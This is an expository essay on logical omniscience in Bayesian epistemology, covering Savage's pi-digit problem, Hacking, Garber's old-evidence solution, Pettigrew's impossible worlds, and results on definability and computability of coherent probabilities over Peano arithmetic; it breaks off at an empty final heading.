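L. J. Savage set out the best-known axioms of personal probability in *Foundations of Statistics* (1954). In *Difficulties in the theory of personal probability* (1967), he considered a person who has to bet on a remote digit of pi. To comply with Savage's theory, this person would have to compute the digit, even if the computation cost more than the person could win. Savage asked whether the theory could allow for that cost. He was inclined to think that any attempt would end in paradox, but he could not prove it.

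### Hacking's weaker notion of possibility

Hacking's *Slightly more realistic personal probability* (1967) was a reply to Savage's article, printed directly after it in the same issue of *Philosophy of Science*. Ramsey and de Finetti's classic argument rules out any set of bets that loses money in every possible case. It yields the usual axioms of probability only if the possible cases are those that logic allows. Hacking proposed counting as possible every case that the reasoner does not yet know to be false.

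This makes a difference because, according to Hacking, people do not know all the consequences of what they know. Someone can know A, know that A implies B, and know how to draw the inference, yet not know B because she has never put the two together. A schoolgirl may have worked out 83 × 97 = 8051 for homework and know that a prime is not a product of two smaller numbers, but if she has never asked herself whether 8051 is prime, it is still possible for her that it is.

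The probability axioms then apply only as far as her knowledge goes. She must give a sentence probability 1 once she knows that it is a logical truth, and 0 once she knows that it is a contradiction. She must follow the usual addition rule for "A or B" once she has recognised which sentence says "A or B" and which says "A and B". When she draws an inference, she rules out a possibility and changes her probabilities, much as she would after an observation. A reasoner who pays 49 cents for a ticket on "8051 is prime" is no longer open to a Dutch book, because she wins in one of the cases she cannot exclude. Somebody who sells her the ticket after dividing 8051 by 83 knows that she will lose, but only because he has information she lacks.

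As Garrabrant and colleagues objected, Hacking's rules don't determine what probability a sentence should have before the reasoner draws the inference. A reasoner who has tried only the divisors 2, 3, 5 and 7 could give "8051 is prime" a probability of 0.49 or 0.999 and satisfy the rules either way. MacFie (2017), in *Plausibility and probability in deductive reasoning*, quotes Kurt Gödel on a case that shows this gap, the claim that, for every n, some digit of pi between the n-th and the n²-th is not 0. Gödel said that the claim's probability converges to 1 as one checks larger and larger n. The logician George Boolos wondered whether it makes sense to ask at which n the probability passes 0.999.

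Under the presumption of independence, if the digits behave like independent random ones, the chance that the five digits strictly between the third and the ninth are all 0 is 1 in 100,000. All later cases together add almost nothing to that chance, so the probability passes 0.999 once someone has checked n = 2. But this answer depends on a guess about the digits, and Hacking's rules give no reason to make that guess.

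Personal probability doesn't fix anyone's starting opinion about coins either, as a defender can reply. But the ordinary axioms tightly constrain how a person's opinions about coins relate to each other, so shared evidence tends to bring different people into agreement. Hacking's rules weaken those constraints wherever the reasoner has not yet noticed a logical relation, which is where she most needs guidance.

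### The problem of old evidence

For some time philosophers could treat logical omniscience as a harmless simplification, unrealistic about mathematics but good enough for empirical science. Clark Glymour's *Theory and Evidence* (1980) made that hard to believe. On the standard Bayesian account, as Eells, in *Bayesian Problems of Old Evidence*, states it, evidence E confirms a theory T for a person if P(T given E) is greater than P(T). Suppose the person already knows E, so that P(E) = 1. Then P(T and E) = P(T), and

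P(T given E) = P(T and E) ÷ P(E) = P(T).

Evidence that a scientist already has therefore cannot confirm a new theory, but scientists often argue from such evidence. In 1915 Einstein supported general relativity with the orbit of Mercury, whose closest point to the Sun moves forward by about 43 seconds of arc per century more than Newton's theory predicts. Astronomers had known about the discrepancy for more than half a century.

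Garber noticed that this raises two puzzles. A physicist who has accepted general relativity for years still regards Mercury's orbit as good evidence, although it no longer raises her confidence. Garber was content to say that it would have raised her confidence if she had not already known about it. But this answer does not explain Einstein's case, because his confidence actually rose in 1915.

On Garber's account, Einstein learned that his theory implied the old figure. If a scientist designs a theory to produce a known figure, its success in producing the figure should not make him more confident, because he took that into account from the start. A logically omniscient scientist is always in this position, because he sees every consequence of a theory the moment he thinks of it and can never discover later that it explains something he knew. An adequate account of how people learn from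 experience therefore requires an account of how they learn logical facts. The rule that Garber drew from Good's work also fails here. Under that rule, Einstein would raise P(E given T) to 1, but it is already 1 because E is certain.

### Garber's answer

Garber distinguished two views of what Bayesian theory is for. On the first, it describes an ideal scientific robot whose language can express every hypothesis, every observation and all of mathematics. On the second, it is more like a pocket calculator, into which a scientist enters only the few sentences that matter to a particular problem. The robot has to be certain of every logical truth. The calculator treats each sentence as an unanalysed unit, and the possible cases are all the ways of marking those units true or false.

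One of the units can be L, the sentence "T entails E". Since the calculator cannot look inside L, some of its cases make L true and others make L false, and L can have any probability. The scientist can learn L in the same way as she learns anything else, by applying Bayes' theorem. Suppose that E is already certain and that she starts with these probabilities:

| | L true | L false | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
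| T true | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| T false | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Total | 0.4 | 0.6 | 1 |

When she proves L, only the first column remains. T accounts for 0.3 of that column's total of 0.4, so her probability for T rises from 0.5 to 0.75. If she had instead proved that T does not entail E, her probability for T would have fallen to 0.2 ÷ 0.6, or about 0.33. In Garber's own example, the probability rises from 0.4 to 0.75.

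L should behave at least a little like a claim about entailment, so Garber added a rule: anyone certain of both A and "A entails B" must be certain of B. In symbols,

P(A and B and "A entails B") = P(A and "A entails B").

He proved that a reasoner can follow this rule without being logically omniscient. Except where a truth table would connect the sentences, P(T) and P(L) can take any values strictly between 0 and 1, and there are infinitely many ways to assign the remaining probabilities so that E is certain, the rule holds and learning L raises the probability of T.

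### Objections to Garber

Because of the same freedom, Garber's solution shows only that a Bayesian can represent Einstein's reasoning, not that Einstein reasoned well. If T and L together instead get 0.1, T without L 0.4, L without T 0.3 and neither 0.2, T still starts at 0.5, but learning L lowers it to 0.25. Garber's rules permit this table too. He showed that learning L raises T exactly when L is more probable if T is true than if T is false. In the first table those probabilities are 0.6 and 0.2, but there is no general reason to expect such a difference. If T is an arbitrary hypothesis in biology and E is Kepler's laws, whether T is true has no bearing on whether it entails E. Garber admitted that he had not found any illuminating description of when one should expect the difference.

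The rule about entailment also adds no constraint in the case it is meant for. When E is certain, "T and E and L" has the same probability as "T and L" whatever L means, so the table would look the same if L were the sentence "Einstein was left-handed". Garber's answer is that the meaning of L comes from outside the calculator, which seems fair, because the meanings of T and E do too. But it means that the theory doesn't describe any of the mathematical reasoning.

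Garber's proposal still requires some logical omniscience, because the scientist must be certain of every tautology in her small language, meaning every sentence that is true in all rows of its truth table. This is easy with four atomic sentences, but with 100 there are about 10^30 rows, and no algorithm can always identify tautologies quickly unless P = NP. The proposal therefore depends on keeping the language small.

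Glymour had seen an early version of the solution before his book appeared, and he agreed that what matters is the discovery of a structural connection between theory and evidence. But he concluded that philosophers should study that connection, and that degrees of belief are at best a by-product. In his view, evidence supports a hypothesis when one can use the evidence, together with some auxiliary theory, to calculate an instance of the hypothesis.

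Garber replied that such connections are too easy to find. For almost any equation in physics and any set of figures, even from a sociological survey, someone can invent an auxiliary theory that makes the figures an instance of the equation. Glymour needed a way to say why only a few of these connections matter, and probabilities can provide one. This is a good reply to the claim that probabilities serve no purpose. But because the probabilities come from the scientist's own prior, they reflect her judgement that the auxiliary theory is silly without explaining why it is.

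Garber's solution applies to Einstein's case only if Einstein was at first unsure what his theory implied for Mercury, and if finding out raised his confidence. Garber left open whether this happened. Glymour suggested at a conference that it did, but Garber did not examine Einstein's case, or those of Copernicus and Newton, in detail.

### Limited languages and measured incoherence

Garber's scientist picks her sentences by hand. Haim Gaifman, a logician who had studied probability measures on sentences since the 1960s, looked for a more principled way to limit them in *Reasoning with Limited Resources and Assigning Probabilities to Arithmetical Statements* (2004). The framework he published with Marc Snir in 1982 gives every arithmetical truth probability 1, so it leaves no room for doubts about arithmetic (Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel, *At the Edge of Putnam's Program*, 2026). The 2004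 paper made probabilities relative to a restricted set of sentences. The reasoner has to respect the implications she can derive using only those sentences, but may be uncertain about anything whose derivation needs others.

For example, the stock might contain "8051 is prime", the sentences saying that 2, 3, 5 and 7 divide 8051, and the steps of those four divisions. The reasoner must then give each divisibility claim a probability of 0, but may give "8051 is prime" a probability of 0.49, because nothing in the stock refutes it. Once the stock includes the multiplication of 83 by 97, that probability must be 0. A limit on sentences is more orderly than a limit on effort, because whatever follows from a derivation within the stock is also available within it. But people also learn mathematical facts from teachers, diagrams and sudden insight, so Pettigrew (2020), in *Logical ignorance and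 logical learning*, prefers not to assume that all of a person's reasoning at a given time takes place in one impoverished language. A separate line of work, computable Bayesian epistemology, limits the probabilities themselves to those that an algorithm can calculate.

Teddy Seidenfeld, Mark Schervish and Joseph Kadane returned to Savage's digit of pi in *What Kind of Uncertainty Is That?* (2012). They saw less need to redefine possibility. In de Finetti's theory, a reasoner does not have to assign a probability to every sentence, so she can decline to assign one to a claim about the digit. If she does price a $1 ticket on the digit at 10 cents, she is incoherent, and they suggested measuring how incoherent she is. This keeps the classic standard of coherence while recognizing that some people depart from it further than others.

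The simplest measure of this kind is the guaranteed loss on a single ticket, and it can rise even when someone reasons correctly. Suppose a ticket pays $1 if 8051 is prime. Before doing any division, the reasoner pays 11 cents for it, which she is bound to lose because 8051 is composite. After she correctly divides by 2, 3, 5 and 7 and finds no factor, she pays 49 cents and is bound to lose that. By this measure she is more than four times as incoherent after the four divisions as before them. The loss shows how far her price is from the truth, so it is a poor guide to how well she has reasoned.

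### Betting and accuracy without omniscience

Pettigrew applied Hacking's idea to another leading argument for the probability axioms, which James Joyce published in 1998. Joyce's argument concerns accuracy instead of money. A common measure of inaccuracy is the sum of the squared distances between each probability and the truth, where a true sentence counts as 1 and a false one as 0. Suppose that a reasoner gives 0.49 to "8051 is prime" and 0.60 to "8051 is not prime". Her inaccuracy is 0.51² + 0.60² = 0.620 if the number is prime, and 0.49² + 0.40² = 0.400 if it is not. If she had chosen 0.445 and 0.555, she would have scored 0.616 or 0.396, which is better in both cases. Under Joyce's argument, probabilities are irrational when some alternative is more accurate in every possible case.

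If she changes her second number to 0.51, no other pair of probabilities is more accurate in both cases. But 8051 is composite in every logically possible case. If only those cases count, probabilities of 0 and 1 have an inaccuracy of 0 everywhere, and anyone who chooses different ones is irrational. The accuracy argument requires omniscience for the same reason as the betting argument, and Hacking's change removes the requirement from both.

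Pettigrew argues that the change is right, not merely convenient. A choice is not irrational just because another would have turned out better, or even because another would have been better in every case that could really have occurred. Someone who doesn't know that the civil rights leader Stokely Carmichael later took the name Kwame Ture may think it possible that Carmichael was a protégé of the activist Ella Baker and that Ture was not. This is impossible, since they are the same man, but a bet that allows for it is not foolish. Pettigrew holds that being rational means doing as well as one can from one's own limited perspective. The cases that matter are therefore those the person has not ruled out by observation, reasoning or any other means. Both arguments then support the weaker requirement that a person's probabilities be a weighted average of the truth values in her remaining cases.

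He illustrates it with three sentences, A, B and C, where C is the sentence "A or B". For someone who has not looked at the form of C, eight cases remain, one for each way of making the three sentences true or false. Every assignment of probabilities is then an average of this kind, even one that makes C less likely than A. When she notices that C is "A or B", she can rule out four of the cases. P(C) must now be at least as large as both P(A) and P(B), and no larger than their sum. If she then learns that A and B cannot both be true, she can rule out another case, and P(C) must equal P(A) + P(B).

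Pettigrew also specifies how her probabilities should change, which the rule based on Good's work did not. Suppose that she understands C and gives A, B and C probabilities of 1/4, 2/3 and 3/4. These correspond to weights of 2/12 on both A and B being true, 1/12 on A alone, 6/12 on B alone and 3/12 on neither. When she learns that A and B are incompatible, she removes the first weight and scales up the rest so that they add to 1. A falls to 1/10, B to 6/10 and C to 7/10. If no such set of weights can reproduce someone's plan for updating, that person is open to a Dutch book made up of bets before and after the discovery, and another plan would be more accurate in every remaining case.

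This covers some learning that Garber's method leaves out. Garber's scientist learns that T entails E by becoming certain of L, a sentence she had already considered. She needs L because, if her only cases concerned T and E, learning the entailment could only remove the case in which T is true and E is false, which already has probability 0. But someone who has L on her list without understanding how it relates to T and E cannot learn that relation by becoming certain of a sentence on the list. She has to directly rule out the case in which L and T are true and E is false.

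### Impossible worlds

Philosophers call these cases worlds. An impossible world is a way things could not be, because it breaks a law of logic or mathematics. One example is a world in which 8051 is prime, and Pettigrew mentions another in which the axioms of arithmetic hold but there are finitely many primes. Some philosophers take such worlds to be as concrete as our own, some build them out of facts, and others identify them with sets of sentences. Pettigrew's theory is compatible with all of these views, because it requires only that every sentence under consideration be true or false in each world.

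Using impossible worlds in this way raises a well-known worry. If every world must obey the simplest rules of reasoning, then a world containing A and "if A, then B" also contains B. Because every proof is a chain of such steps, a world that contains the axioms also contains every theorem, and any reasoner restricted to such worlds is logically omniscient again. If the worlds need not obey any rules, then there is a world for every assignment of true and false, as in the case of eight worlds, and no set of probabilities is ever irrational. Some philosophers have tried to allow only worlds whose contradictions are subtle, but nobody has found a clear boundary between subtle and blatant contradictions.

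Pettigrew answers by letting the worlds depend on the person. He has taught logic for years and has proved many times that "if p, then q" implies "if not q, then not p". He has ruled out every world where this fails, so he must be certain of it, but a first-year student need not be. The philosopher Sinan Dogramaci had objected in 2018 that such a requirement is empty, because for any sentence there could be somebody who has not ruled out its being false. Pettigrew agrees that there is no sentence everybody must be certain of, but replies that this does not make the requirement empty, because each person must still be certain of some sentences and can fail to be. For example, his proof might rule out every world where a sentence is false, yet through some lapse he might still give it a probability of 0.5.

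That deals with emptiness, but omniscience is harder to avoid. A student might know the axioms of propositional logic and understand that, in general, B is true whenever A and "if A, then B" are true. If this understanding rules out every world that violates it, then only worlds containing all the theorems remain, and she must be certain of tautologies she has never seen. Pettigrew considers a similar objection, that a sentence might be true in all of a person's remaining worlds without her noticing. He replies that this cannot happen, because she can rule out worlds only by her own cognitive activity.

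The reply works only if a reasoner who understands a general rule does not immediately rule out every world that violates it, but rules out each one separately as she applies the rule. Hacking's view requires the same, since his reasoner knows A and "if A, then B" but has not yet put them together. Pettigrew leaves open which mental acts rule out which worlds, and says this belongs to a different project. Until somebody completes that project, his theory avoids both omniscience and emptiness only by assuming that people rule out worlds at a suitable pace.

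### When it is worth calculating

Hacking and Pettigrew both use a theorem that Good published in 1967 to explain why people should still work things out, even if they are allowed to be uncertain about whatever they have not worked out. Suppose somebody has to make a decision and can first obtain some information without effort or expense. She should expect, by her present probabilities, to choose at least as well with the information as without it, and better if it might change her choice. If obtaining the information takes effort or money, she should obtain it when the expected improvement outweighs them. Pettigrew applies this to calculation, and points out that Savage seems to have known the theorem by 1954.

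It gives a definite answer in Savage's own example. Suppose a ticket costs 10 cents and pays $1 if a remote digit of pi is 7, and the bettor gives each possible digit a probability of 1 in 10. If she buys the ticket without computing the digit, her expected gain is zero. If she computes it first, there is a 1 in 10 chance that it is a 7 and she gains 90 cents by buying the ticket. Otherwise she keeps her money, so her expected gain from computing is 9 cents. If computing costs more than that, she should guess, and she breaks no rule by doing so.

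The same reasoning explains why logical omniscience looks like an ideal. A being that could calculate instantly and without using any resources would have reason to do every calculation that might improve a decision. Its observations would still take resources, so it might reasonably be ignorant about the world. A person who doubts an easy tautology can be criticized because she could check it in a few seconds, but a student may reasonably doubt a formula that would take him an hour to check.

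Savage's suspicion of paradox still holds in one respect. Working out whether a calculation is worth doing takes another calculation, and if the bettor has to decide whether that one is worth doing, that takes a third, and so on. MacFie leaves this regress out of his model by assuming that the theorist who assesses the reasoner has no limits on her thinking, and he concedes that this is false.

Because the best answer to any single question is the truth, MacFie suggests judging methods by their average accuracy over many questions. By this measure, testing for divisibility by 2, 3, 5 and 7 improves a reasoner's probabilities. For the numbers from 8001 to 8100, a reasoner who gives each number a probability of 0.11 of being prime has an average squared error of about 0.098. A reasoner who first does the four divisions, then gives 0.49 to the 22 numbers that remain and 0 to the others, has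 an average squared error of about 0.055.

The result depends on the choice of questions. Among numbers of the form n² − 49 with n above 8, all of which are composite, the reasoner who never divides has an average squared error of 0.012. The one who does the four divisions assigns a 0.49 probability of being prime to every number that survives them, including 8051, so she does worse whenever more than about one in twenty survive. MacFie accepts that grouping a question with others introduces subjectivity, so two careful people may disagree about the probability of the same statement.

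## Logicians' probabilities on sentences and the limits of computing them, 1955 to 2026

Pettigrew's reasoner spreads her probability over the cases she has not yet ruled out. From the 1950s onwards, a few logicians studied the opposite extreme, a reasoner who has ruled out everything that logic excludes and who can make claims about infinitely many things at once. They found an exact description of coherent probabilities on sentences. Later work showed how far such probabilities are from being computable.

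### Probabilities as measures on models

In *Probabilities Over Rich Languages, Testing and Randomness* (1982), Gaifman and Snir credit Rudolf Carnap with the first programme for assigning probabilities to the sentences of a formal language. Carnap's language had names and simple properties but no words for "every" or "some", so it could not express general laws. In *Inductive Coherence* (2016), Garrabrant, Fallenstein and colleagues trace the study of probabilities in mathematical logic to Łoś's *On the axiomatic treatment of probability* (1955) and Gaifman's *Concerning measures in first order calculi* (1964). Gaifman allowed all of first-order logic and any probabilities that obey the axioms. In 1966 Dana Scott and Peter Krauss extended his results to languages with infinitely long sentences.

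A model of a language is a collection of objects together with a meaning for each symbol, which makes every sentence true or false. For example, if a language has a name for each toss of a coin and the predicate "lands heads", then an endless sequence of heads and tails is a model, and "toss 2 lands heads" is true in some sequences and false in others. A measure assigns sizes to sets, as area does, so that the sizes of separate sets add up, even when there are infinitely many of them. Given any measure of total size 1 on the models, we get coherent probabilities by assigning each sentence the size of the set of models in which it is true.

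The converse also holds, so there are no other coherent probabilities. It takes four steps to get from a coherent P to a measure:

1. Let each sentence stand for the set of models in which it is true. Sentences that exclude each other stand for sets with no model in common, and their probabilities add up, so P already behaves like a measure for finitely many sets.
2. Infinitely many sets could still cause trouble. There might be a series of ever smaller sets whose probabilities all stay above 0.1, although no model belongs to all of them.
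3. Suppose there is such a series. No model makes all the corresponding sentences true, so together they lead to a contradiction. A proof of the contradiction is finite and uses only finitely many of them, so one of the sets in the series is already empty and has probability 0.
4. With that trouble excluded, a standard theorem of measure theory extends P to a measure on every set that one can build from the original ones.

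Step 3 is the compactness theorem of first-order logic. In a lecture at the International Congress of Mathematicians in Stockholm, Łoś had assumed that the probabilities add up over infinite lists. Fenstad (1964) used the theorem to improve on that lecture in *Algebraic Logic and the Foundation of Probability*.

Fenstad also covered expressions with free variables, such as "x is white", which are true of some objects in a model and false of others. He proved that the probability of such an expression is an average of its probabilities within each model. For example, if half the weight is on a model where 90 per cent of objects are white and half is on one where 50 per cent are, "x is white" can get a probability of 0.7. Łoś had already announced this result, but Fenstad thought Łoś's proof was incomplete because it did not show that two expressions true of exactly the same objects in a model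 get the same probability there.

P depends only on which sentences are true in each model, so complete consistent extensions of PA can replace the models. Such an extension is a set of sentences that includes all of PA's theorems, contains either A or "not A" for every sentence A, and never leads to a contradiction. Giving probability 0.7 to the sentence that PA is consistent means putting 70 per cent of the total weight on extensions that contain this sentence.

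In *Can logic be combined with probability?*, Howson (2009) credits Gaifman, Scott and Krauss with a theory of consistency and consequence for probabilities, patterned on ordinary logic. For instance, if A has probability 0.6 and B has probability 0.7, every measure on models that agrees with these figures gives "A and B" a probability of at least 0.3.

### The Gaifman condition

A general law about infinitely many objects implies each of its instances, but the instances may not imply the law. The Gaifman condition requires the probability that everything has a property to be the limit, as n grows, of the probability that the first n named things all have it. Equivalently, the probability that something has the property must be the limit of the probability that at least one of the first n named things has it.

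If a coin is fair, the first n tosses all land heads with probability 1/2ⁿ. This shrinks to 0 as n grows, so under the Gaifman condition "every toss lands heads" has probability 0. A more open-minded reasoner could assign probability 0.1 to a coin that always lands heads and 0.9 to a fair one. The first n tosses then all land heads with probability 0.1 + 0.9/2ⁿ, which shrinks to 0.1, so "every toss lands heads" has probability 0.1. By Bayes' theorem, seeing ten heads in a row raises that probability above 0.99.

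Without the condition, a coherent reasoner could be certain of every instance and still doubt the law, because she could suppose that some toss without a name lands tails. For coins this is odd but harmless. Arithmetic has similar models, with extra "numbers" beyond 0, 1, 2 and the rest, and a coherent P can leave doubt about independent sentences only because these models exist.

### Putnam's demands and Gaifman and Snir's answer

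Mercier and colleagues start from two demands that Hilary Putnam set for a logic of inductive reasoning, in work that began in 1956. The logic's language should be rich enough for "the formalization of empirical science as a whole", and its probabilities should be accessible. Putnam thought of such a logic as the design for a "learning machine", so ideally an algorithm would calculate the probabilities.

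Gaifman and Snir met the demand for a rich language by adding a few empirical predicates, such as "toss n lands heads", to the language of arithmetic. A scientist can use this language to state very complex hypotheses, such as that the tosses follow a certain computer program or that they look random by some precise standard. Every model contains only the ordinary natural numbers, so arithmetical sentences have their actual truth values and only the empirical facts vary. Gaifman and Snir also imposed the Gaifman condition.

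The probabilities of finite combinations of simple facts, such as "toss 1 lands heads and toss 5 lands tails", determine the probabilities of all other sentences, because the Gaifman condition requires the probability of an "every" or "some" sentence to be the limit of the probabilities of finite combinations of its instances. Gaifman and Snir proved that, as a reasoner observes one simple fact after another, her probability for any hypothesis tends to 1 if it is true and to 0 if it is false. Two reasoners who are equally dogmatic, meaning that they rule out the same things at the start, will also come to agree. Both results hold with probability 1 under the reasoner's own prior, and Gaifman and Snir point out that neither result includes an estimate of how long convergence takes.

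A simple prior shows how much this qualification matters. Laplace's rule says to expect heads with probability (k + 1)/(n + 2) after k heads in n tosses. Suppose heads and tails strictly alternate, starting with heads. The rule gives the successive outcomes probabilities 1/2, 1/3, 1/2, 2/5, 1/2, 3/7 and so on. The product of these numbers tends to 0, so under the Gaifman condition the law of alternation starts at probability 0 and stays there. The reasoner will keep giving heads a probability of about 1/2 on each toss, however long the pattern continues. The theorem still holds, because her own prior gave such a sequence probability 0.

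She could reserve some probability for alternation, but every computable prior has a gap like this. An algorithm can construct a sequence by always choosing the outcome that is less likely under the prior, or either outcome if the two are too close to tell apart. The probability of the first n outcomes tends to 0 as n grows, so the prior gives probability 0 to the law that describes the sequence, even though a short program can generate it. In Laplace's case, with ties going to heads, this procedure produces the alternating sequence. Gaifman and Snir proved more generally that a prior must be harder to define if it is to rule out fewer consistent hypotheses.

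### What happens when arithmetic is fixed at its truths

Assigning probability 1 to every true sentence of arithmetic and 0 to every false one rules out logical uncertainty, and it also means that we cannot always work out the probabilities. For a fair coin, the sentence "toss 1 lands heads, or there are infinitely many twin primes" has probability 1 if the twin prime conjecture is true and 1/2 if it is false, so nobody can work out which without settling the conjecture.

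Alfred Tarski proved in the 1930s that truth for sentences of arithmetic in general is not definable in arithmetic. A function is definable in arithmetic if some formula about natural numbers fixes its values to any desired precision. Undefinability is a stronger limit than uncomputability, because every computable function is definable, and so are many that no algorithm can compute. To see why truth is not definable, give each sentence a code number and suppose that a formula True(x) held for exactly the codes of true sentences. By a method of Gödel's, one could then write a sentence, with code number c, that is equivalent to "the sentence with code number c is not true". This sentence would be true if and only if it was not true, so no such formula exists.

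In Gaifman and Snir's framework, an arithmetical sentence has probability 1 exactly when it is true. Defining P in arithmetic would therefore define arithmetical truth, which is impossible, so P cannot be computed either. Gaifman and Snir knew this, so they called a prior definable if its values on finite combinations of simple empirical facts are definable, since those values fix the rest. The fair coin has a very simple prior by that standard. Mercier and colleagues object that such combinations contain no arithmetic apart from the names of numbers, so the definition covers none of the sentences that made the rich language desirable. The objection seems right, because the twin prime example has a simple prior in Gaifman and Snir's sense but still has an unknown probability.

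Mercier and colleagues also claim that the Gaifman condition follows automatically once every model contains only the named objects, which is wrong as stated. Someone could be certain that exactly one toss in the endless sequence lands heads, but give each particular toss probability 0. Such probabilities can obey all the rules for finitely many sentences, yet they give "some toss lands heads" probability 1 and "one of the first n tosses lands heads" probability 0 for every n. The preprint's proof relies on a measure that Gaifman and Snir obtained by assuming the condition. But the mistake does not make P easier to define, because Tarski's theorem applies whenever all arithmetical truths have probability 1.

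### The Gaifman condition over Peano arithmetic

If P has to respect only what PA can prove, models with extra numbers are allowed again, and independent sentences could have probabilities between 0 and 1. Mercier and colleagues prove that if P also satisfies the Gaifman condition, every sentence of arithmetic gets probability 1 if it is true and 0 if it is false.

The argument starts with sentences that a finite calculation can check, such as "8051 is prime". PA proves or refutes each of these, so a coherent P gives it the right value, 1 if it is true and 0 if it is false. The next case is a sentence of the form "some number has property F", where a finite calculation can check F for any given number. If the sentence is true, some number n has F, so P gives 1 to "n has F" and therefore to the sentence. If it is false, P gives 0 to "one of the first n numbers has F" for every n, and by the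 Gaifman condition the sentence's probability is the limit of these values, which is 0. A sentence of the form "every number has F" is the negation of "some number lacks F", so it gets the right value too. The same argument then applies to properties that contain a "some" or an "every", and repeating it covers every sentence of arithmetic. The twin prime conjecture takes two rounds, since it says that for every number there is a larger prime p for which p + 2 is also prime.

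The preprint's statement of the theorem gives the probability of "A or B" as P(A) × P(B) when A and B are mutually exclusive. It should be P(A) + P(B), which the preprint uses elsewhere and the proof requires.

The sentence "PA is consistent" shows what the Gaifman condition adds. If PA is consistent, then for each number n it can prove that n does not encode a proof of a contradiction. A coherent P gives each of these instances probability 1 but may give the general sentence 0.7, because in some models one of the extra numbers counts as encoding such a proof. The Gaifman condition requires probability 1 for the general sentence too. This is correct, but a P that is always correct would again define truth, which Tarski's theorem rules out. William Sawin and Abram Demski had earlier found a related conflict for probabilities that an algorithm only approaches.

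### Priors that an algorithm can approach

Definable coherent probabilities do exist if the Gaifman condition is dropped. Mercier and colleagues build one with a standard construction from logic. They start with the theorems of PA and go through all sentences in order, adding each one to the collection unless the collection so far refutes it, in which case they add its negation. The result is a complete consistent extension of PA. Assigning probability 1 to every sentence in it and 0 to every other sentence is coherent.

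No algorithm can carry out this construction directly, because it may never become clear that a sentence has no refutation. But an algorithm can guess and correct its guesses. It provisionally adds the first sentence, searches for a refutation, and switches to the negation if it finds one. The guess about the second sentence depends on the guess about the first and may change with it. The first n guesses change at most 2ⁿ − 1 times in total, so each eventually stops changing, and the probabilities are limit-computable.

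A reasoner whose probabilities are all 0 or 1 cannot learn anything from evidence. Mercier and colleagues therefore construct several extensions from different empirical starting points and take a weighted average. One extension might begin with "toss 1 lands heads" and another with "toss 1 lands tails", each with weight 1/2. Seeing toss 1 land heads then moves all the weight to the first extension. This is learning only in a minimal sense, because each extension also contains an answer to every other question. After one toss, the reasoner would be certain of the result of every later toss and of every independent sentence.

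A limit-computable prior can give every independent sentence a probability strictly between 0 and 1. In *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues state that this is true of a logical inductor, a reasoner that sets betting prices on sentences and revises them every day. Its prices converge to coherent probabilities with this property.

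### Why no algorithm computes coherent probabilities

An algorithm that calculates coherent probabilities to any desired precision would be better. Mercier and colleagues prove that there is none for Peano arithmetic (PA), on the usual assumption that PA is consistent. Suppose there were such an algorithm, and let A₁, A₂, A₃, … be a list of all the sentences of arithmetic.

1. The probabilities of A₁ and "not A₁" add up to 1, so at least one of them is positive. Calculate both with increasing precision until one is clearly above 0, and write that sentence down. Nobody needs to know whether the other is exactly 0, which no finite calculation might reveal.
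2. Suppose that the sentences written down so far, joined by "and", form a sentence B with positive probability. Then P(B and A₂) + P(B and not A₂) = P(B), so again at least one of the two is positive. Calculate until one is clearly above 0, and write down A₂ or "not A₂" accordingly. Go on in the same way with A₃ and all later sentences.
3. The sentences written down at any stage are consistent with PA, because a coherent P gives 0 to anything that PA refutes. The whole infinite list is then consistent as well, since a proof of a contradiction would use only finitely many of its sentences.
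4. The list contains A or "not A" for every sentence A. It also contains every theorem of PA, because the negation of a theorem has probability 0 and can never be chosen. It is therefore a complete consistent extension of PA, and an algorithm has computed it.

The work of Gödel and J. Barkley Rosser rules this out. Gödel's 1931 argument requires more than consistency, and the list may contain false sentences, so the proof needs the stronger version that Rosser published in 1936. The idea can be explained with a program R that has access to its own code and uses the algorithm to check whether the list contains the sentence "R prints 0". If it does, R prints 1, and otherwise R prints 0. Either way R stops after finitely many steps, so PA can prove what it prints. If the list contains "R prints 0", then PA proves that R prints 1, and the list contradicts PA. If the list does not contain it,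 then PA proves that R prints 0, and the list lacks one of PA's theorems.

The same trick gives a stronger result without the list. Suppose an algorithm could estimate the coherent probability of every sentence with an error below 0.5. Let R compute the estimate for "R prints 0", then print 1 if the estimate is at least 0.5 and 0 otherwise. If R prints 1, the sentence's coherent probability is 0, but the estimate was at least 0.5. If R prints 0, the coherent probability is 1, but the estimate was below 0.5. The error is at least 0.5 in both cases, so no algorithm can estimate coherent probabilities even this roughly for all sentences.

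These arguments depend on a language that can describe programs and a theory that can prove what they print. Coherence alone does not make probabilities uncomputable, as an example from *Probabilities on Finite Models* (Fagin 1976) shows. In a language with a single relation, "x points to y", each sentence is true in some share of all possible arrangements of n objects. "Some object points to every object" is true in about 1 per cent of the arrangements of 10 objects and in about 1 in 50,000 for 20. Fagin proved that for every sentence this share tends to 0 or 1 as n grows. It tends to 1 exactly when the sentence follows from a complete set of axioms that Gaifman had introduced. The limits are coherent probabilities, and an algorithm can compute them by searching for a proof from these axioms of the sentence or of its negation, one of which must exist.

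### Convergence without an error bound

For PA, a reasoner who wants coherent probabilities can compute only guesses that converge to them. No algorithm could tell her how far each guess might be from its limit, because the guesses and error bounds together would let her compute the probabilities. She also cannot compute guesses that only rise towards the limit for every sentence. The probabilities of A and "not A" add up to 1, so rising guesses for "not A" would give her upper bounds on the probability of A that fall towards it, and she could again compute both probabilities.

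Mercier and colleagues contrast this with statistics, where scientists also rely on methods that are exactly right only in the limit. Someone who tosses a coin 1,000 times knows that the share of heads will be within about 3 percentage points of the true chance in 95 per cent of such experiments. Someone running a limit-computable prior knows only that the guess will stop changing at some point. If "8051 is prime" comes first in the construction described earlier, its guessed probability is 1 until the search for refutations finds one, and 0 from then on. The final guess is right, but the earlier guess of 1 is much worse than the 0.49 that a person gets from four divisions.

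Conditional probabilities have the same problem. Each is a ratio of two priors, so it is also limit-computable, but small errors in the priors can change it greatly. If the current guesses are 0.001 for "A and B" and 0.002 for B, and each could be off by 0.001, then the probability of A given B could be anything from 0 to 1.

Mercier and colleagues conclude that a limit-computable prior is as useless to finite beings as one that cannot be defined in arithmetic. This is fair if we know only that the prior's guesses converge, but it goes too far for limit-computable methods in general, because some also meet requirements on the guesses they make along the way. A logical inductor has no computable error bound either, but no efficient trading strategy with bounded losses can make unlimited profit from its prices, which constrains those prices long before they converge.

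### Weaker requirements and richer languages

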